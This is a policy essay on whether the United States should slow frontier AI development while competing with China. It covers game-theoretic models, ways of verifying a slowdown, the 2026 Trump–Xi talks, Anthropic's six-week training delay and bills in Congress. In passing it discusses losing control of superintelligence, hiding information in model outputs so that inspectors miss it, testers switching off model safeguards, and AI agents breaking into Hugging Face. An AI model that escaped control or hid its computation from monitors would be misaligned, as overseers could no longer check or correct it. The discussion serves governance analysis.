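The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results, though an intelligence agency might. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) had argued that their search for weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Anthropic's Mythos.

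This gives Stanley's supporters a good argument. The country with the best hacking model can find and repair the flaws in its own networks before a rival has a model that finds the same flaws. Every week of delay shortens its lead and so leaves less time for these repairs.

The American lead in hacking may already be short. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind, and K3, which came out a month later, did better than GLM-5.2. K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real target would probably be harder. But if the useful lead is about four months rather than six, a six-week delay would use up about a third of it.

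That is a real drawback, and supporters of a slowdown have to show that the extra safety outweighs it. It would be smaller if companies kept working on defensive tools during the slowdown and gave the NSA and the owners of important networks early access to models they had already trained. Many owners are slow to install repairs, so finding flaws faster would mostly add to their backlog.

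## Whether a slowdown would have to be one-sided

The loss estimates so far all assume, as Stanley did, that American companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on. Whether China would carry on depends partly on what Beijing expects Washington to do, and vice versa. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, is the usual tool for such problems.

### Two games

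Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below measure how good each outcome is for each country, with the American payoff first in each pair.

Most people who call AI an arms race have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

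If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. With these payoffs, an American promise to slow down would be a mistake even if Washington were certain that Beijing would keep a matching promise.

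Now suppose that racing also endangers the country that races, because hurried developers are more likely to lose control of their own AI. Racing alone is then worse than slowing down together:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Writers on the subject call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt; "trust game" will do for all three. The best American choice now depends on $p$, the chance that China slows down. Slowing is worth $4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Slowing is better if

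$$1 + 3p > 2 + p, \quad \text{so if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. Stanley is therefore right in either game if he meant only that the United States should not slow down when China is certain to continue. To reject a coordinated slowdown as well, he would have to believe that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a trust game in which China would probably race. Better inspections could change the mind of someone who merely distrusts China, but they would not change a country's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

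### Accident risk and the prize for winning

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived the condition that separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In their model, the country that develops AGI first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. Either country can go faster by neglecting safety, but if either does, both suffer harm $c$ from accidents, misuse and war. If only one country neglects safety, the other has a chance $x$ of less than one half of coming first.

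Two careful countries would each have an even chance, so hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning by $0.5 - x$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and a trust game if $c$ is larger. Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 30 percent chance against a hurried one. Hurrying alone then gains $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 2, they are in a trust game.

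In this model, a country should always rush if its rival does, because the damage is the same whether one or both of them neglect safety. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two rushing countries may be more dangerous than one. If so, rushing in response to a rival is a worse choice than it appears in the model.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, puts the condition in terms of probability. Let $W$ be how good it is to win the race to superintelligence, $D$ how bad a catastrophe would be, and $P$ the chance that building superintelligence causes one. If the rival has stopped, racing on is a mistake once

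$$P > \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. It is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to China does not come into this formula, because a country whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to. (It does affect how much trust a country needs before it stops.)

These thresholds are too favourable to a slowdown. The post compares building superintelligence with not building it at all, but a slowdown would remove only part of the risk.

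Some critics think the risk is very small. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving AI software will become autonomous and all-powerful. Anyone who agrees will choose a low value for $c$, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. But the same doubt lowers $A - B$, because an AI that never becomes all-powerful is worth less.

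In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over even a nuclear-armed rival. An AI that could defeat such a rival could also threaten its owner if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very suddenly, since rivals would otherwise catch up, and sudden improvement leaves the least time to make it safe. They add that a rival might attack data centres to stop the project, and that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to take over their own country.

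They conclude that the race is a trust game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The figures are invented, but they show how much less trust a country needs when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race.

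Another of their examples shows that danger alone does not make restraint rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

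Stanley did not mention superintelligence in the quoted words, and he may have been thinking of more ordinary advantages in hacking or military planning. Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence, and their argument is about the race. The prisoner's dilemma fits best if frontier models remain powerful tools that people can control. But the benefit of winning would then also be closer to the modest military advantage that a few months' lead seems to give in areas other than hacking.

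### When one country is ahead

Both games treat the two countries as equals, although the United States is probably ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

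Capabilities vary at random between 0 and $\mu$. If $n$ teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu = 1$, the chance is 50 percent. Five teams raise it to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

Information can make the race more dangerous. If the same two hostile teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. With that knowledge, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A fully hostile leader uses its whole lead for safety and still wins. In the model, this one-sided slowdown is the leader's best choice. It is close to Amodei's rule that democracies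 can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this approach by allowing a loss of control to be worse than losing to a rival. They compare racing, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, with a "pause" that eliminates the risk. A country that pauses can still win in their model, so the pause is closer to a very careful slowdown. $C$ measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1.

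The table applies their formulas to one of the cases they plot, in which the winner takes everything and skill counts for much more than luck. The 90 percent figure is only an example of a strong lead.

| Country | Chance of winning if both act alike | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, in an even race | 50% | $C$ of 1.6 or more | $C$ of 8.9 or more |
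| Leader | 90% | Always | $C$ of 1.0 or more |
| Laggard | 10% | $C$ of 3.7 or more | $C$ of 16.8 or more |

In an even race, a catastrophe would have to be almost nine times as bad as victory is good before it made sense for one country to pause alone, which supports Stanley's argument. For a country with a strong lead, the threshold is much lower. If $C$ is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader is better off pausing because, although its chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 percent.

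Stanley's supporters can point out that the trailing country does exactly what they fear, and that nobody knows how to convert a lead of four to eight months into a chance of winning. The 15 percent is also a rough estimate, which the paper bases on surveys of researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Still, the paper gives a clear case in which a self-interested country should slow down alone. That case depends on a large lead, so a close race is a better argument against a one-sided slowdown than a comfortable American lead is.

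In practice, the answer depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite polls, experts' statements and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. That evidence is of little use for judging the views of Trump, who had dismissed the premise of Amodei's essay. The LessWrong post notes that Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but its author was unsure what to make of that.

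### The case for racing and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could later use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly uses some of its lead for safety.

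Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who quote Stanley in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), doubt that the plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence, and then accept American terms. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. That judgment is a little harsh, since Trump's June memorandum does require tests and "controllable" systems. But a lead improves safety only if someone is willing to give some of it up by slowing down, and Trump refused to do that when Amodei asked.

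The American Enterprise Institute argued more bluntly that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that it pointed to the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, who had announced more than $53 billion in investment and a plan to develop superintelligence. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to compete, but not how the Chinese government would respond to a US offer to slow down if China did too.

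Sarah Kreps gave a different reason for speed in "Racing toward clarity", her chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She argued that developing AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable. If governments are most nervous while they do not know who will get AGI or what it can do, a shorter wait might be safer. Rendall and colleagues also worry about uncertainty, but expect a race to add to it. Nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so each side could overestimate its strength in a crisis, or fear that the other was about to pull far ahead. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either country would start a war over this, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

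In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang compared a future AI race with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unbearable. If several powers did this, the result would be "global Russian roulette". Their warning directly challenges the fourth step of Stanley's argument, that losing the lead would be worse than the risks of continuing.

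They proposed deterrence, with each power ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to seize control through AI. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to below 3, the game would become a trust game, even if neither country trusted the other more than before. But cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

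Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, questions whether there is a race at all. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were in such a race, at least in public. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from a sense of urgency.

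Wu's announcement counts somewhat against this view. Stanley also doesn't need to show that China wants superintelligence, only that its companies would keep improving their models, which they have done quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point matters more for trust, because if Beijing is not yet racing, it is more likely to accept a coordinated slowdown. American officials could also help start a race by insisting that one is already under way.

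A government also has choices that the tables leave out. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on development fail, because whoever reached superintelligence first would know more about controlling it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI makes possible, rather than race or restrict the pace. An official who fears a loss of control could support either policy and still agree with Stanley about one-sided slowdowns.

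### Checking that a rival has slowed

In early June, Anthropic described how hard it would be to verify a coordinated slowdown. ABC News (2026) reported that the company considered AI "far easier to conceal than missile silos", but in Anthropic's original post, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark applied those words to training runs. The difference matters because a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, though it is much easier to hide what its chips are doing.

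Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mostly change who was in front. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to build the inspections and trust behind their missile treaties, and Favaro and Clark did not think the world had that long for AI.

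Several kinds of check are possible, and each has a gap:

| Check | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | How much computing power each country has | Smuggled chips, undeclared domestic ones and those sold before counting began |
| Counting data centres, for example by satellite | Where the largest sites are | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is used for |
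| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | How hard the chips are working and how much they communicate | Training that imitates ordinary use |
| Inspecting sites | Whether declared chips are present and set up as agreed | Undeclared sites, and changes between visits |
| Devices on the chips | What each chip is doing; some devices could also switch it off | Older chips without the device, and tampering |

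The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* combines most of them. Countries would declare their large groups of AI chips and accept continuous inspection of them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The drafters point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites.

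*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which would be hard to find. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about finding them, because they expect a superintelligence project to need huge buildings that satellites could see. Both views can be right about the largest sites, but a developer might spread one training run over many small ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists a paper on how far such distributed training threatens controls based on computing power.

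A slowdown would leave existing models in use, so inspectors could not simply look for idle chips. They would have to confirm that the chips were running models and not training new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets out three ways to do this, at least one of which would have to work very well:

- The chips could prove that more than 95 percent of their computation went on declared work.
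- Operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that training could not build on earlier progress.
- Inspectors could recompute the answers a model gives, to make sure that no more than 0.01 percent of the outgoing data could carry hidden information.

The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these standards. The author thinks a year's preparation would probably be enough to introduce recomputation, but is unsure whether recomputation could reduce the hidden share even to 1 percent, which is a hundred times the target. Removing the fast cables between racks of chips is easier and could be done securely within a year. This works because chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data. It could also slow some legitimate uses.

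Chip checks also don't detect more efficient training methods. Rendall and colleagues expect such methods to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Whistleblowers and outside auditors might notice new research, but this would be harder in a closed political system.

A partial slowdown may be harder to verify than a complete stop. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about controlling superintelligence because a project to build it should look different from ordinary AI work. They think a treaty on all AI would fail, since civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout society. Under a slowdown, companies would keep training frontier models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from training that was too large or too fast. If the slowdown limited the computing power used for each model, inspectors could measure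 that.

The inspections could expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that train frontier models apart from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the first group without seeing the second. That would be difficult at the centres planned under the Pentagon's AI Arsenal programme, the largest of which would be able to train models on classified data. Exact knowledge of a rival's capability can also make a race more dangerous, according to *Racing to the Precipice*. An ideal inspection would show whether China was keeping to the agreement while revealing as little as possible about how good its models were.

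### How good the checks would have to be

Imperfect inspections can be enough in a trust game. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China would keep an agreement, which is too low for the trust game above. Inspectors would catch a cheating country 60 percent of the time and never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the chance that China is keeping the agreement rises to

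$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 62.5\%,$$

and slowing down becomes the better choice. Inspectors who caught only slightly more than a third of cheating countries would be enough to pass one half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, checks help only if the countries play repeatedly, because only then can each punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider a rule under which both countries hold back until one cheats, and both race from then on. With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, and 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if, after each round, there is at least a 50 percent chance of another. If cheating could go unnoticed for two rounds, that chance would have to be at least 71 percent.

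So a coordinated slowdown is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, if countries can detect cheating quickly and expect the competition to last. The second condition is less likely to hold. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as the end of the game, after which nobody can punish a cheat. As AGI gets closer, another round becomes less likely and the temptation to cheat grows. Inspections would therefore help most if governments set them up well before AGI is close, but some of the necessary technology does not exist yet.

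## Reactions, the Trump–Xi talks and later decisions, to December 2026

Congress, AI companies and the Chinese government are not known to have replied to Stanley's remark. The only published work known to have picked it up is a paper on the risks of an AI race by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, which quotes him. The lack of replies is unsurprising, because Graham's report was mainly about the number of people using GenAI.mil, Trump had rejected a slowdown nine days before it, and Trump and Xi met the day after it.

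### The Washington summit, 24 September

Trump and Xi held their talks on Thursday 24 September, during Xi's first trip to Washington in more than a decade. They agreed to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. They also set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. These terms come from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue. It added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

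"Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he wants all US documents to use the new term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something much narrower, so the dialogue's name makes its subject sound more exotic than it is. The Korea Times reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) ("Foreign ministry spokesperson answers questions on artificial intelligence"), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

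The announced terms do not define an incident. An obvious candidate is an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served a similar purpose, lowering the risk of a misunderstanding without changing either country's arsenal.

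According to Fortune, the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to keep relations between the two countries stable. Officials could also use such contacts to raise the idea of a coordinated AI slowdown, if either government wanted one.

Stanley's assumption that China would keep developing AI while Americans slowed down went untested. The Chinese spokesperson said the leaders had discussed AI in depth, but neither government announced a limit on development or reported that Trump had asked for one.

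### The Shenzhen meeting, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

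These wordings differ a good deal. Suppose an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. A rule requiring only that a person launch the operation would allow this. A rule requiring people to take part in "any military decisions" would not, because software alone chose the targets.

"Involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each strike, watches on a screen and can stop an attack, or approves a plan days earlier. Bessent did not say which he meant or what makes an action "major", and he described no way for either country to check on the other. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear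 weapons, which is much narrower and more precise than the agreement Bessent described.

China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi's proposal that the two countries coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The omission is more noticeable because the report does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. Beijing may have chosen not to publicise the rule, but the evidence for it is Bessent's statement.

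Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same talks and warned that it could hamper innovation. Xi did not offer to slow down, and he gives up little by calling for human control. Still, Stanley, in the second step of his argument, presents China as the country that would refuse restraint, but in Shenzhen Trump was the one who publicly turned down common rules.

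The rule that Bessent described applies when a military uses AI. It does not limit how much computing power a company uses for training, how capable its next model is or when that model comes out. OpenAI and DeepSeek could both have doubled their pace of development the day after the meeting without breaking the rule. The two militaries could then have used the new models to find targets and plan attacks, as long as a person took part in the decision.

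A rule like this might slow development indirectly, by making speed less valuable in war. If a person has to approve every attack, a model that plans one in a second has little advantage over a model that takes a minute. But each country would have to believe the other was obeying, and neither can check. The rule is also least clear for hacking, where Stanley's case is strongest. Bessent did not say whether breaking into a power company's network counts as a major military action, and an AI agent can move through a network faster than anyone can review its choices.

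The promise requires the Pentagon to give up little, because its spokesman had already said during the dispute with Anthropic that it had no interest in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected then to a company setting the limit, whereas the similar limit in November came from the president.

Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. His argument is close to Stanley's, but he named a more specific threat. He did not mention Stanley or a slowdown in the remarks that Lawder and Chiacu report.

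Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Amodei had asked for action on both in September. The administration was carrying out part of his plan for holding China back, while rejecting the slowdown that a longer lead over China was supposed to make safe.

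Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort. If so, the United States can keep its lead more easily, and a short delay is less dangerous than Stanley's comparison implies. That conclusion is uncertain, though, because Moonshot built a strong model, Kimi K3, despite the chip shortage.

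*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unsettled. Neither Xinhua nor Lawder and Chiacu mention a session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue in Shenzhen, or any progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff

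On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. A division of Stanley's office runs the programme. As of February the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April 2026 the department had yet to finish 29 of the 64 tasks it had set itself in a 2022 plan.

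The department also has a working council on responsible AI, which did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the GAO that the division had been too busy to organise meetings because it was writing guidance on generative AI and helping with government-wide risk-management material. The GAO recommended that the department deal with the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter.

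Stanley inherited most of this. He had been in the job for about a month when the GAO counted the staff, and the council had resumed its meetings before he arrived. The count was eight months old when the report came out, so he may have hired people since. But seven more salaries would be a small expense for a department whose four contracts with AI companies are worth up to $800 million.

The vacancies may even slow the military down. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, good testing helps ensure that systems work as intended and that operators know the systems' limits. An office that wants soldiers to adopt new tools within months therefore has good reason to employ people who can test them.

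The division deals with how the military uses AI, so fully staffing it would not make a company's next model any safer. Its understaffing is more relevant to Trump's claim in September that advanced AI would stay under human control, because three people had been left to do part of the Pentagon's work of ensuring that.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On 18 November, the day before the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. According to the announcement, reprinted by the military equipment site Soldier Systems (2026), the change followed Trump's direction on terminology. The office got a new logo and web address but kept its existing programmes and partnerships. The "AI-first" force described in Hegseth's January memorandum was now called "SI-First".

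Stanley called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". He said the office's mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority". He did not define "sovereign". It probably means AI that the US government controls, which would fit the June memorandum's clause against suppliers that can switch off a system the military depends on.

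Like his testimony in May, the statement is about using AI, not about how fast companies should develop it. But decisive superiority "across every domain" is a more ambitious goal than staying ahead. An official who wants decisive superiority will probably see any reduction in a six-month lead as a loss, while one who only wants to stay ahead can regard part of that lead as spare.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

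On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait slightly slows the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei in September. The halt on releases could also limit distillation by Chinese companies.

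Amodei still considered "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The training delay probably has very little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The day after Amodei's announcement, the group called his post a step in the right direction that did not go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

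A six-week delay to a training run can easily postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic's researchers are still working, so the run may start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Other companies are still training models. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to build some dangerous capability, ten days ahead of OpenAI. With a six-week delay, OpenAI builds it first, only ten days later than Anthropic would have. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone the capability at all.

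The forecasters want a much larger slowdown, so a low estimate helps their case, and no one can check it against events. Even so, an estimate of a few days is more plausible than one of six weeks.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland therefore concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Stanley's supporters could agree that the lead is too short, since that is why a long one-sided slowdown looks dangerous to them.

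To get one, he and his colleagues propose that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. "Unilateral" describes this pause much better than it describes Amodei's plan, because the United States would stop before China had promised anything.

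The pause is closer to Osgood's first steps than to Priestley's disarmament because it has a stated purpose and a condition for ending. But Osgood's steps were small, and the pause could use up the whole American lead within months.

### One company and one country

Anthropic has shown that a leading company can postpone its most important project without a law or a promise from its rivals. This counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, although it is too early to know how many customers Anthropic will lose because of the delay.

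Anthropic's delay is much weaker evidence about a slowdown by the whole country. Chinese developers still face competition from OpenAI and Google, which have not slowed down, so their behaviour in December and January will not show how they would respond if all the American companies did. The delay also puts little of the American lead at risk. The lead shrinks only if Anthropic's next model would have been the best in the country, and then only temporarily, by the gap between that model and the next best American one. If every American company stopped, there would be no other American model to limit the loss.

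The benefits differ in the same way. Anthropic's extra work may make its own next model safer, but not a model that OpenAI is training at the same time. A national slowdown would give every American developer more time. Stanley's supporters therefore cannot cite the two-to-three-day estimate to show that national slowdowns are pointless. Nor can his critics infer from the lack of damage to national security that such slowdowns are safe.

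### The bills in Congress

Congress could make a voluntary delay legally binding, but had not done so by early December. The AI news outlet Transformer described three major proposals in a December article, *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further.

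| Proposal | Effect on the pace of development | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Indirect; it sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Indirect; developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Direct; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
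| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Direct; it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence | Introduced in September; not law |

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Amodei proposed in September, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is too late by Amodei's September timetable for a dangerous swarm of AI agents.

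Stanley's objection applies directly to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, because Congress cannot bind Chinese companies and the pause would be one-sided unless China matched it. The objection applies less well to the SAFE AI Act, because a government could wait to use the power to limit development until China had accepted similar limits. Any coordinated slowdown would need some such power, since a president who cannot hold American companies to an agreement has little to offer Xi.

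The Sanders–Casar bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits of superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If that is right, and if the law covered the military, the Pentagon might have to give up models it already uses, which could fairly be called "disarmament."

Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause, Newsweek reported. Trump could veto any of these bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed by then.
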